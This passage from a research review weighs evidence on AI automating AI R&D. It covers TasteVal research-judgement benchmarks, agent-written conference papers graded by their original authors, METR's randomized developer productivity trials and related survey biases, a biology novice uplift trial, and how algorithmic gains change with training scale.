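| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
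| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

The figure of 2.3 is partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 and then converted the result into expert units using an estimate of how Opus 5 compares with the experts. They trust the trend more than any single model's number. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that.

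Final scores have grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no significant acceleration. Opus 5.5 reaches the expert's final score with less than half the compute, but its own final score is only 14% higher. Scores may rise slowly late in a run, so that a small lead represents many hours of computing. But a model that improves quickly and then stops improving would also have a high multiplier. Fable 5.1 improved its chosen submission after the first 30 hours in only 43% of its runs.

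Opus 5 also needed less than half as much experiment compute for the same score at its highest reasoning effort (a multiplier of 1.29) as at its lowest (0.58). Jaffe and Sherburn then made it produce at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. This raised the multiplier by a further factor of 1.38, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no gain. In those runs, the model often predicted results in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. This is more direct evidence that thinking can replace experiments than anything in the previous section. However, it doesn't give a value for σ, because every run had the same compute budget and an agent with less compute might have planned differently.

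Researchers can save compute by predicting a result well enough to skip the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier scores. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows.

### What TasteVal leaves out

The experts worked for a median of 67 hours on problems that were new to them, whereas a researcher at an AI company may spend months on one question using familiar code. The experts also worked without AI, which most AI researchers now use. On the other hand, the comparison is between the average model run and the best human attempt, and a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. A comparison at equal cost would probably favour the models more.

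Frontier researchers rarely get a reliable score after every experiment. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method from the models on four tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not repeat the tasks under these conditions, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done.

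None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a fundamentally new component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined published methods, and 8% changed a method's structure. The tasks may be too short for invention, in which case they can't show whether people are better at inventing than models.

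Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into two forecasting models. In the AI Futures Model, it raises from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which better judgement alone produces ever faster progress. The other model, by Cunningham and colleagues, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for general ability based on many benchmarks. On TasteVal, each extra ECI point has recently raised the multiplier by about 16%. If AI directed all research, that would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. It would not be enough under any of those assumptions if a third of research spending still went to people and more than about 30% went to experiments. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's 2024 budget exceeded both shares.

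Both calculations assume that AI's judgement improves as fast in frontier research as it does on tasks that run on one chip and return scores quickly. The first also assumes that AI's ability to choose problems improves at the same rate, which TasteVal doesn't test.

### Giving agents a whole research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on much broader problems. They took the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when the tabular data given to a model differs from the data it is meant to handle.

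Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference, with $3,000 for model use, separate credits for chips, and full web access. The original authors set the question without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents had done the engineering, which included reviewing the literature, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, since 9 of the 11 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

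The agents also began with good ideas, similar to the authors' own early approaches. They went wrong when the first results disappointed them:

- **They gave up too soon.** One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried another, with about 110 hours left.
- **They drew large conclusions from weak tests.** They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. After a few failed attempts to build a detector, one agent argued that no such detector could exist, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".
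- **They answered criticism with caveats.** An AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
- **They managed resources badly.** Both spent less than half of their money for model use, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline.
- **They lost track of instructions.** Both papers exceeded the page limit, for which the conference would have rejected them without review.

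Kirgis and colleagues reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The agent found a realistic dataset but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again contributed nothing new.

Two papers can't represent AI research as a whole. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases could have lowered the scores, although the AI reviewers found many of the same faults.

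A bigger limitation is that no person attempted the same task. The original authors took months, and a researcher new to the question might also have failed in six days. The unspent money suggests that resources weren't the main obstacle, but without human attempts we can't tell how far the agents' judgement fell short of a person's.

The models in these runs are no longer the newest. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. There is also some evidence on choosing problems. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents picked their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI reviewers gave the papers average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. Of the 20 reviews, 19 rated the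 main answer as partly predictable from the study's design.

### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals before anyone carried them out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals, drawn from a set of 50, in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

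They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. That includes Claude Opus 5, whose final scores on TasteVal averaged 11% above the best experts'.

However, the researchers' preferences are a weak standard. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. They had 90 minutes to read and score about 15 proposals, or about six minutes per proposal, plus four minutes per proposal for discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might have been right.

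Some of the models' errors also had little to do with research judgement. Each proposal answered a question, and the models gave too much weight to how well it did so, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

A larger benchmark would reduce the noise but would not solve the problem of what standard to score judgement against. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels are also opinions because they come from conference reviewers.

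### Why the results differ

Differences between models can't be the main explanation. Opus 4.8 came close to the best experts on TasteVal, wrote both of the rejected papers, and did no better than chance on TASTE. The tests themselves differ in several ways:

| | TasteVal | TasteVal without scores | Shadow evaluations | TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A set problem | A set problem | A broad question | Two proposals |
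| Feedback during the task | Results and a score | Results only | Results and written reviews | None |
| Standard | Hidden data | Hidden data | The papers' authors | Researchers' preferences |
| People under the same conditions | Yes | No | No | Roughly |

Agents seem to do much better when their work has a clear score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten AI safety problems with measurable outcomes, such as making a small model less deceptive. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. TASTE's difficulty for models therefore doesn't come from its subject, AI safety.

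The shadow evaluations show that feedback alone is not enough. The written reviews mentioned the hand-picked data and unsupported conclusions that the authors later criticised, but listed them among many minor complaints. An agent can tell immediately from a score whether a change helped, but with a review it has to work out which criticism means the project should start again.

The choice of judge also affects the results. According to Kirgis and colleagues, *When AI Builds Itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic, 2026) cites Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions as evidence of self-improvement. A language model decides whether each session succeeded. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own AI reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the authors rejected outright, and another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. If AI judges are equally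 lenient in the coding sessions, the reported success rate is too high, though the rise could still be real.

### An experiment that could reconcile them

To find out which of these differences matters, an experimenter could vary them one at a time, starting from unpublished papers with measurable results. The paper on detecting changed data would suit this, because a detector can be scored on hidden datasets. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) has already built tasks from five published papers by removing each paper's method and keeping its data and scoring programs. An agent running on GPT-5, now an old model, beat the papers' baselines in only one of 15 runs.

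Agents and people new to the topic would work under four conditions, with the same coding agent and the same compute:

| | Score visible during the work | Score hidden until the end |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter sets a precise problem | Similar to TasteVal | Similar to TasteVal without scores |
| The participant gets only a broad question | Not yet tried | Similar to the shadow evaluations |

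Hidden data would then provide one measure of every result. Expert reviewers, including the original authors, would provide another, without knowing which reports came from people. *Into the Unknown* (2026) already does part of this by giving scientists three follow-ups to their own paper without revealing which AI system wrote each. If human reports were included, an editor would have to put all the reports into the same style, because reviewers could otherwise recognise the agents' dense prose.

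If agents match people only when they can see the score, TasteVal's multiplier applies mainly to research with quick, reliable scores. If they do worse than people on broad questions even when they can see the score, their weakness is in choosing what to try. If they do well on the hidden data but reviewers still prefer the human reports, the hidden-data scores and the reviewers' ratings measure different things.

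At TasteVal's prices, eight problems with three people in each condition would cost about $880,000, and six agent runs in each condition would add about $54,000. Broad questions would take longer and so cost more. Judging by the spread across TasteVal's four problems, eight might be just enough to detect a halving of the agents' multiplier when the scores are hidden. Detecting a change in the agents' lead over people would take more problems, because human results vary too.

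A cheaper test could focus on the point where the agents in the shadow evaluations went wrong. The experimenter would save a project just after its first idea failed, ask several people and several agents what to do next, have the coding agent carry out every suggestion, and compare the outcomes to see whose choices worked best.

Researchers could test the TASTE proposals in the same way. The 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, so they would need to run 50 projects. Baig and colleagues based their proposals on human-written ones that allow up to $15,000 of compute a month for four months. At that rate, compute for all 50 would cost at most $3 million, plus the labour of people or agents.

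## Trials of people working with and without AI

People and agents now do much AI research together, and tests of agents working alone leave this out. To measure the uplift that AI gives people, an experimenter randomly chooses which tasks or people get AI, then compares the average results with and without it. In the best-known of these trials, AI slowed people down. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies an improvement.

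### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomised tasks rather than people. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that the developers already knew well, with five years of experience on them on average. Each developer went through the same steps:

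1. List real pieces of work, such as bugs to fix, that should take at most two hours each.
2. Forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. Let a simulated coin flip mark each task "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed".
4. Do the work, get it through the project's usual review, and report the hours spent.

The result is the percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

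The forecasts measure how difficult the tasks are, so that the comparison is not distorted if one group happens to contain more hard tasks. Developers could choose not to use AI even when it was allowed, so the trial measures the effect of having access to AI, not of using it every time.

Defining the tasks before the coin flip is important because AI can raise the number of lines of code or completed code changes without any increase in useful work. Earlier field studies used these counts and found gains of 14–51%. Thomas Kwa of METR later found that ten of the developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed change when AI was allowed (Kwa, 2026), so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain.

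Becker and colleagues found that the 246 tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Machine learning experts had predicted a 38% cut, and economics experts a 39% cut.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet inside Cursor, a code editor that more than half of them had never tried. They were also experts working on mature code with strict standards, which left AI little room to help. The error in the developers' own estimates is more relevant today. They misjudged AI's effect on their recent work by about 39 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust any estimate that relies on asking people how much AI helps them.

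### Why the second trial gave no clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
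| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A time change of −18% means working about 1.22 times as fast, and −4% means 1.04 times as fast. Both intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because some people and tasks were missing from them.

Some developers refused to join the trial because they would have had to work without AI. They are probably the ones who gain most from it, so the trial understates the speed-up.

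Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One left out tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks also makes the measured speed-up too small.

Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour gave developers less reason to accept working without AI, which probably worsened the first two biases. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more.

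**Unfinished tasks.** Some developers were less likely to complete tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandon the longest ones, the measured average time without AI will be too short, and the estimated speed-up will again be too small.

Developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy. Counting the waiting time made AI look slower than it was, while forgetting the time spent checking on the agent made it look faster. Timing tasks one by one also tends to miss the benefit of running several agents in parallel.

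Some developers also chose tasks that suited agents, which would make the speed-up larger than on their ordinary work. Some said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. The time saved exaggerates the benefit if the code was worse with AI, and understates it if the code came with more tests and documentation.

METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), tries to estimate the difference. AI cut task time by 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. TFD estimates that the true cut would be roughly 20% if half of the tasks and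 developers were missing from the sample and resembled those that gained most.

Even that may be too low, because the missing tasks may be unlike any task in the data. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI, and AI cuts the time for seven of them by 5% and for the other three by 90%. If the developer withholds those three from the trial, it shows a saving of 5%, but the saving across all ten is about 30%.

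### Other ways to run the trial

METR has listed several designs it might use instead. They solve different parts of the problem:

| Design | What it improves | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A short, intensive trial with higher pay | More people agree to work without AI and keep to the rules | A few unusual days may not resemble normal work |
| Fixed tasks set by the experimenter | Nobody can withhold a task | The tasks are less realistic, and nobody knows them as well as their own projects |
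| Randomising by person | People have less reason to withhold particular tasks, and can organise all their work around AI | More people refuse, and the results are much noisier |
| Observational data | Nobody has to give up AI | There is no comparison group |

Randomising people adds noise because a few fast developers can end up in the same group, whereas randomising tasks puts fast and slow developers in both groups. The interval in METR's first trial implies that the natural logarithm of task time had a standard deviation of about 0.62 after allowing for the forecasts. If developers also had lasting differences with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale, and each did 14 tasks, a trial that randomised people would need about ten times as many developers as one that randomised tasks to be equally precise.

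A short trial with good pay and fixed tasks is probably the best way to get a clean estimate of AI's effect on speed. But the estimate would cover only those tasks, and the first trial's result was surprising because the developers were working on their own projects.

In an observational study, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript, and METR divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent. The ratios ranged from 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio had an average of 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others had between 1.05 and 1.52.

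METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit. The language model's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and the transcripts leave out everything the staff did without Claude Code. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In one check of eight code changes, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. Transcripts record what people did with AI but not what they would have done without it, which the coin flip was used to estimate.

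"Without AI" is also getting harder to define. The first METR trial allowed search engines in the no-AI condition, although some of them use AI. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who run such trials see every control condition as relative to some earlier technology. For example, programmers had automatic code completion long before they had agents. Participants also know which condition they are in, so their expectations may affect how they work.

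### Comparing an older model with a newer one

An experimenter could drop the no-AI condition and randomly assign each task either the newest model or one from, say, nine months earlier. Far fewer people would refuse to take part, since nobody would have to work without AI. If both models run inside the same software, participants may not know which one they are using.

This comparison also comes closer to measuring how much research output rises when AI improves by a given amount, which matters more for forecasts of acceleration than the total benefit of AI over no AI. Suppose researchers work 1.2 times as fast with a model that scores six points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each point then adds about 3% to their speed, and that figure can be used directly in a model of AI improving itself.

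Detecting a small difference between two models takes many tasks. Assuming results vary as much as they did in METR's first trial, an 80% chance of detecting a newer model's advantage would require about 1,300 tasks if people work 10% faster with it than with the older model, 360 if they work 20% faster, and 73 if they work 50% faster. The models compared should therefore be at least a generation or two apart.

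Companies could run such trials cheaply. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often release products in stages anyway. If a company randomly chose which research teams got a new internal model first, the teams still waiting would be the comparison group. It would need to keep both the old and new models unchanged during the trial, because developers sometimes update a model without announcing it.

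Small studies have compared two generations of tools. According to RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI had 20 experienced users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, solve tasks with both Copilot and a newer agent, in random order. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar trial in which AI researchers use two generations of frontier models.

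The design has its own weaknesses. People adapt their habits to the newest model, so they may use an old one badly at first. They might still withhold tasks that only the new model can do, which is a milder version of METR's problem. Estimating the total uplift from AI also requires multiplying the gains from several comparisons. Four successive gains of 1.2 times make about 2.1 times, but the errors accumulate too, and people's tasks change between comparisons.

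### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid all these practical problems but rely on people's own judgement. METR's survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026, included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median answers put the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on the wording of the question. The median answer for speed was 3 times. The typical respondent remembered the value of their work being 1.3 times what it would have been without AI in March 2025, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

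METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these numbers. Its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Two questions that should have produced matching answers produced different ones. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to respond.

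The figure that respondents recalled for March 2025 is also suspect, because METR's first trial measured a slowdown around that time. The two groups did different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the survey provides no evidence that its respondents judge their gains more accurately than the developers in that trial did. Surveys of AI companies' own staff, such as the one in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), have the same problem.

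METR suggests asking managers about their employees instead of employees about themselves. Researchers could also calibrate a survey by giving the same questions to people in a randomised trial, as Becker and colleagues did with their 16 developers. If people overestimate their gains by a fairly constant amount, researchers could correct for it in later surveys.

### Trials closer to machine-learning research

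Software development is only part of AI R&D. The closest trial to machine-learning research so far seems to be in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 published papers. Some of the papers were from the social sciences, and the rest were award-winning machine-learning papers. The researchers chose at random who would attempt each paper and whether that person could use an agent running on GPT-5.4. At least one person tried each paper with the agent and another tried it without.

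Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. That is probably an underestimate, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with it did. Apart from some initial set-up, the agent did all the work in 19 of its 25 sessions. A person could have spent most of that time on something else, so the agent may have saved much more human labour than session time.

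Three features of the trial limit what we can conclude from it about AI R&D. The five participants were also co-authors of the study. Nobody checked the reproduced results against a verified answer. And reproducing a paper means running someone else's code, which is the kind of well-defined work that agents do best. Most of the benefit came from help with installing software, running code and finding the right files. The work needed little research judgement, which is where agents did worst in the shadow evaluations.

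Anthropic is running a randomised experiment that gives quantitative social scientists access to Claude Code, and surveyed 1,260 of them in early 2026 as a baseline. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of people doing original machine-learning research with and without current AI agents.

### Benchmark scores and actual uplift

AI systems' test scores can be a very misleading guide to uplift, as a trial in biology shows. By early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Many experts therefore expected AI to help beginners a great deal in the laboratory.

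Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped 153 people with little or no laboratory experience do laboratory work. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Of the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without.

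This comparison had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a modest benefit. By a rough calculation, the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI tripled the completion rate. Other measures were more favourable to AI. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of people without AI. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62.

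Part of the gap between benchmark and laboratory results comes from manual skill, which matters little in AI R&D. Other causes could apply to any kind of research. The models often recommended wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners could not always tell. About 40% of participants never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. A benchmark leaves out both problems because it supplies the right question and marks the answer. The gap is probably smaller in AI R&D, because an experienced AI researcher would catch more mistakes than a beginner and an agent that runs its own code can catch some itself, but nobody has measured how much smaller.

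The biology trial also shows how slow this kind of evidence is to produce. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which AI companies released four new frontier models.

### Why faster tasks do not mean equally faster research

Suppose a trial showed that AI makes researchers four times as fast at coding, and that coding takes up 40% of their time. A day's work would then take 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.7 days, making them 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, they would be only 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as fast. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), the effect of AI on any field likewise depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

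However, researchers may change what they work on when coding takes less time. They may run more analyses and spend less time debating which one to run. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three measures. Uplift on old tasks is the time AI saves on the work people did before they had it, and uplift on new tasks is the time it saves on the work they do now. Uplift in value is the increase in what their work is worth, and it normally lies between the other two.

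How far apart these are depends on how well extra code can make up for less of everything else. This is another elasticity of substitution, but between a researcher's tasks instead of between labour and compute. For coding that is four times as fast and used to take 40% of the time, the three measures come out as follows:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
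| Share of time spent coding afterwards | 14% | 40% | 73% |
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Uplift in value | 1.43 | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.43 | 2.20 | 3.18 |

The calculation assumes that people divide their time sensibly. The table may partly explain why METR's respondents reported a threefold gain in speed but at most a twofold gain in value. Someone who builds an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week appears to have saved a week, but might never have built it by hand. METR calls such projects "Cadillac tasks". They can raise uplift on new tasks without limit while adding almost nothing to the value of the work.

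The measured uplift also depends on when the time shares are measured. In its transcript study, METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 20 hours, so the uplift is 2.5. But if coding took half of the day before AI, the uplift on the old tasks is only 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6. Trials such as METR's fall in between, because developers proposed their tasks without knowing whether they would have AI.

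Researchers' labour is only one input to AI R&D. If experiment compute is fixed and σ = 1, a 1.43-fold gain in researchers' output raises research effort by 12% with Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.33 on labour, or by 22% with Kwa's weight of 0.55. To double research effort on the same compute, researchers would have to produce about eight times as much under the first weight, or 3.5 times as much under the second. If AI speeds up only 40% of their work and they keep doing the same mix of tasks, they cannot reach either figure, however fast that 40% becomes.

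## Whether small-scale discoveries hold at large scale, and how much progress is data

Fixed compute limits AI research much less if ideas that work in a $25 training run also work in a frontier model. If researchers have to retest most ideas near full scale, each advance takes up a large part of the cluster. Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

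Scale also affects how much a discovery helps after it is made. If some methods save a larger fraction of compute in larger training runs, a company whose training runs can't grow gets less from them.

### Adding and removing improvements at several sizes

To find out how a gain changes with scale, an experimenter trains models of several sizes with and without an improvement, then works out how much more compute the old version needs at each size to predict unseen text equally well. If it needs, say, three times as much at every size, testing small models is enough. If the multiple changes with size, a test on small models gives the wrong estimate of the gain for large ones.

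Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran this experiment on three designs: the LSTM, which most language models used before the Transformer began replacing it in 2017; a modern Transformer; and a Transformer with four components changed back to older versions. The models were tiny, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips.

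For each design, the avoidable part of the prediction error fell in proportion to C^(−α), where C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Modernising the Transformer therefore reduced the compute needed by a small factor that hardly changed with scale, while replacing the LSTM with a Transformer reduced it by a factor that grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. By these fits, the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

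Gundlach and colleagues identified one other gain that depends on scale, this time by calculation. In 2020, researchers advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study showed that developers should increase model size and training data equally. The two rules give similar results in small runs, but the older one wastes more compute as runs grow.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the savings to about 10^22 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute), which was typical of notable models in 2023 but far below the largest training runs. These are the gains since 2012:

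| Source of the gain | Compute saved | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations reduce the compute needed by only about 20-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite the results as showing progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at frontier scale. Over ten years, those rates would compound to 58-fold and 9,500-fold. The latest version of the paper implies slightly lower rates of about 1.3 and 2.1 times a year.

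These findings also mean that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) depends on the baseline model. A series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same algorithms appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Someone who used only the first comparison would report exponential algorithmic progress even though the algorithms hadn't changed.

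### How firm the extrapolation is

The difference in slope between the LSTM and the Transformer looks real, but the compute it saves at 10^22 FLOP is very uncertain. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP or below, so the estimate extrapolates by at least four orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total gain would be 485-fold, and if it were 25% larger, the gain would be 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

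On the other hand, the estimate may leave out some gains that grow with scale. It treats mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the saving rises with compute. They disagree on its size, with one putting it at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20-fold at only 10^20.

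Other gains shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Their advantage was larger on smaller models. Many earlier claims of speed-ups came from comparing a carefully tuned new method with a badly tuned old one.

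Bad tuning could also explain some of the shrinkage. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that one family of optimisers keeps its advantage if researchers adjust the settings properly as models grow. Tuning is a practical problem for any scaling experiment, because an experimenter who tunes carefully at small scale and carelessly at large scale will find that almost every improvement appears to stop working.

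### Better algorithms without the compute to use them

Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show why this matters for an intelligence explosion. Most forecasts assume that capability is proportional to algorithmic efficiency times training compute (T):

capability = A · T

The alternative is an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to make use of them:

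capability = min(A, T) · T

Here are both formulas with invented numbers:

| A | T | A · T | min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose AI systems take over research when A and T are both 100, and training compute then stays fixed. Under the first formula, a tenfold improvement in algorithms makes capability ten times higher. Under the second, capability stays at T² = 10,000 however good the algorithms become. This would be true even if labour could easily replace experiment compute, because the limit is the compute for training the final model.

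The formulas agree in every row except the third, where algorithms have improved more than compute has grown. If A and T have always grown together, we cannot use past data to determine which formula is right. Under the second formula, forecasters could also mistake growth in compute for progress in algorithms. Between the third and fourth rows, a tenfold increase in compute raises capability 100-fold. Anyone who calculated A by dividing capability by compute would conclude that algorithms had improved tenfold, although they had not changed.

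The real world seems to lie somewhere between these formulas. Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to estimate how much algorithmic efficiency would have risen from 2017 to 2025 if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. It would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so progress after the Transformer would look much slower. Even using a doubling time of 13 months instead of 7 would nearly halve an estimate of r, the returns to research, that relied on growth at the frontier.

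### Did growing compute shape what researchers found?

Cunningham and colleagues reply to their own argument. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected training runs to keep growing. A company had little reason to spend years improving small runs when it could soon afford one ten times larger. It also had no way to test methods that needed far more compute than anyone had. If compute stopped growing, researchers (or AI systems) would look for different methods, as some academic groups with small budgets already do.

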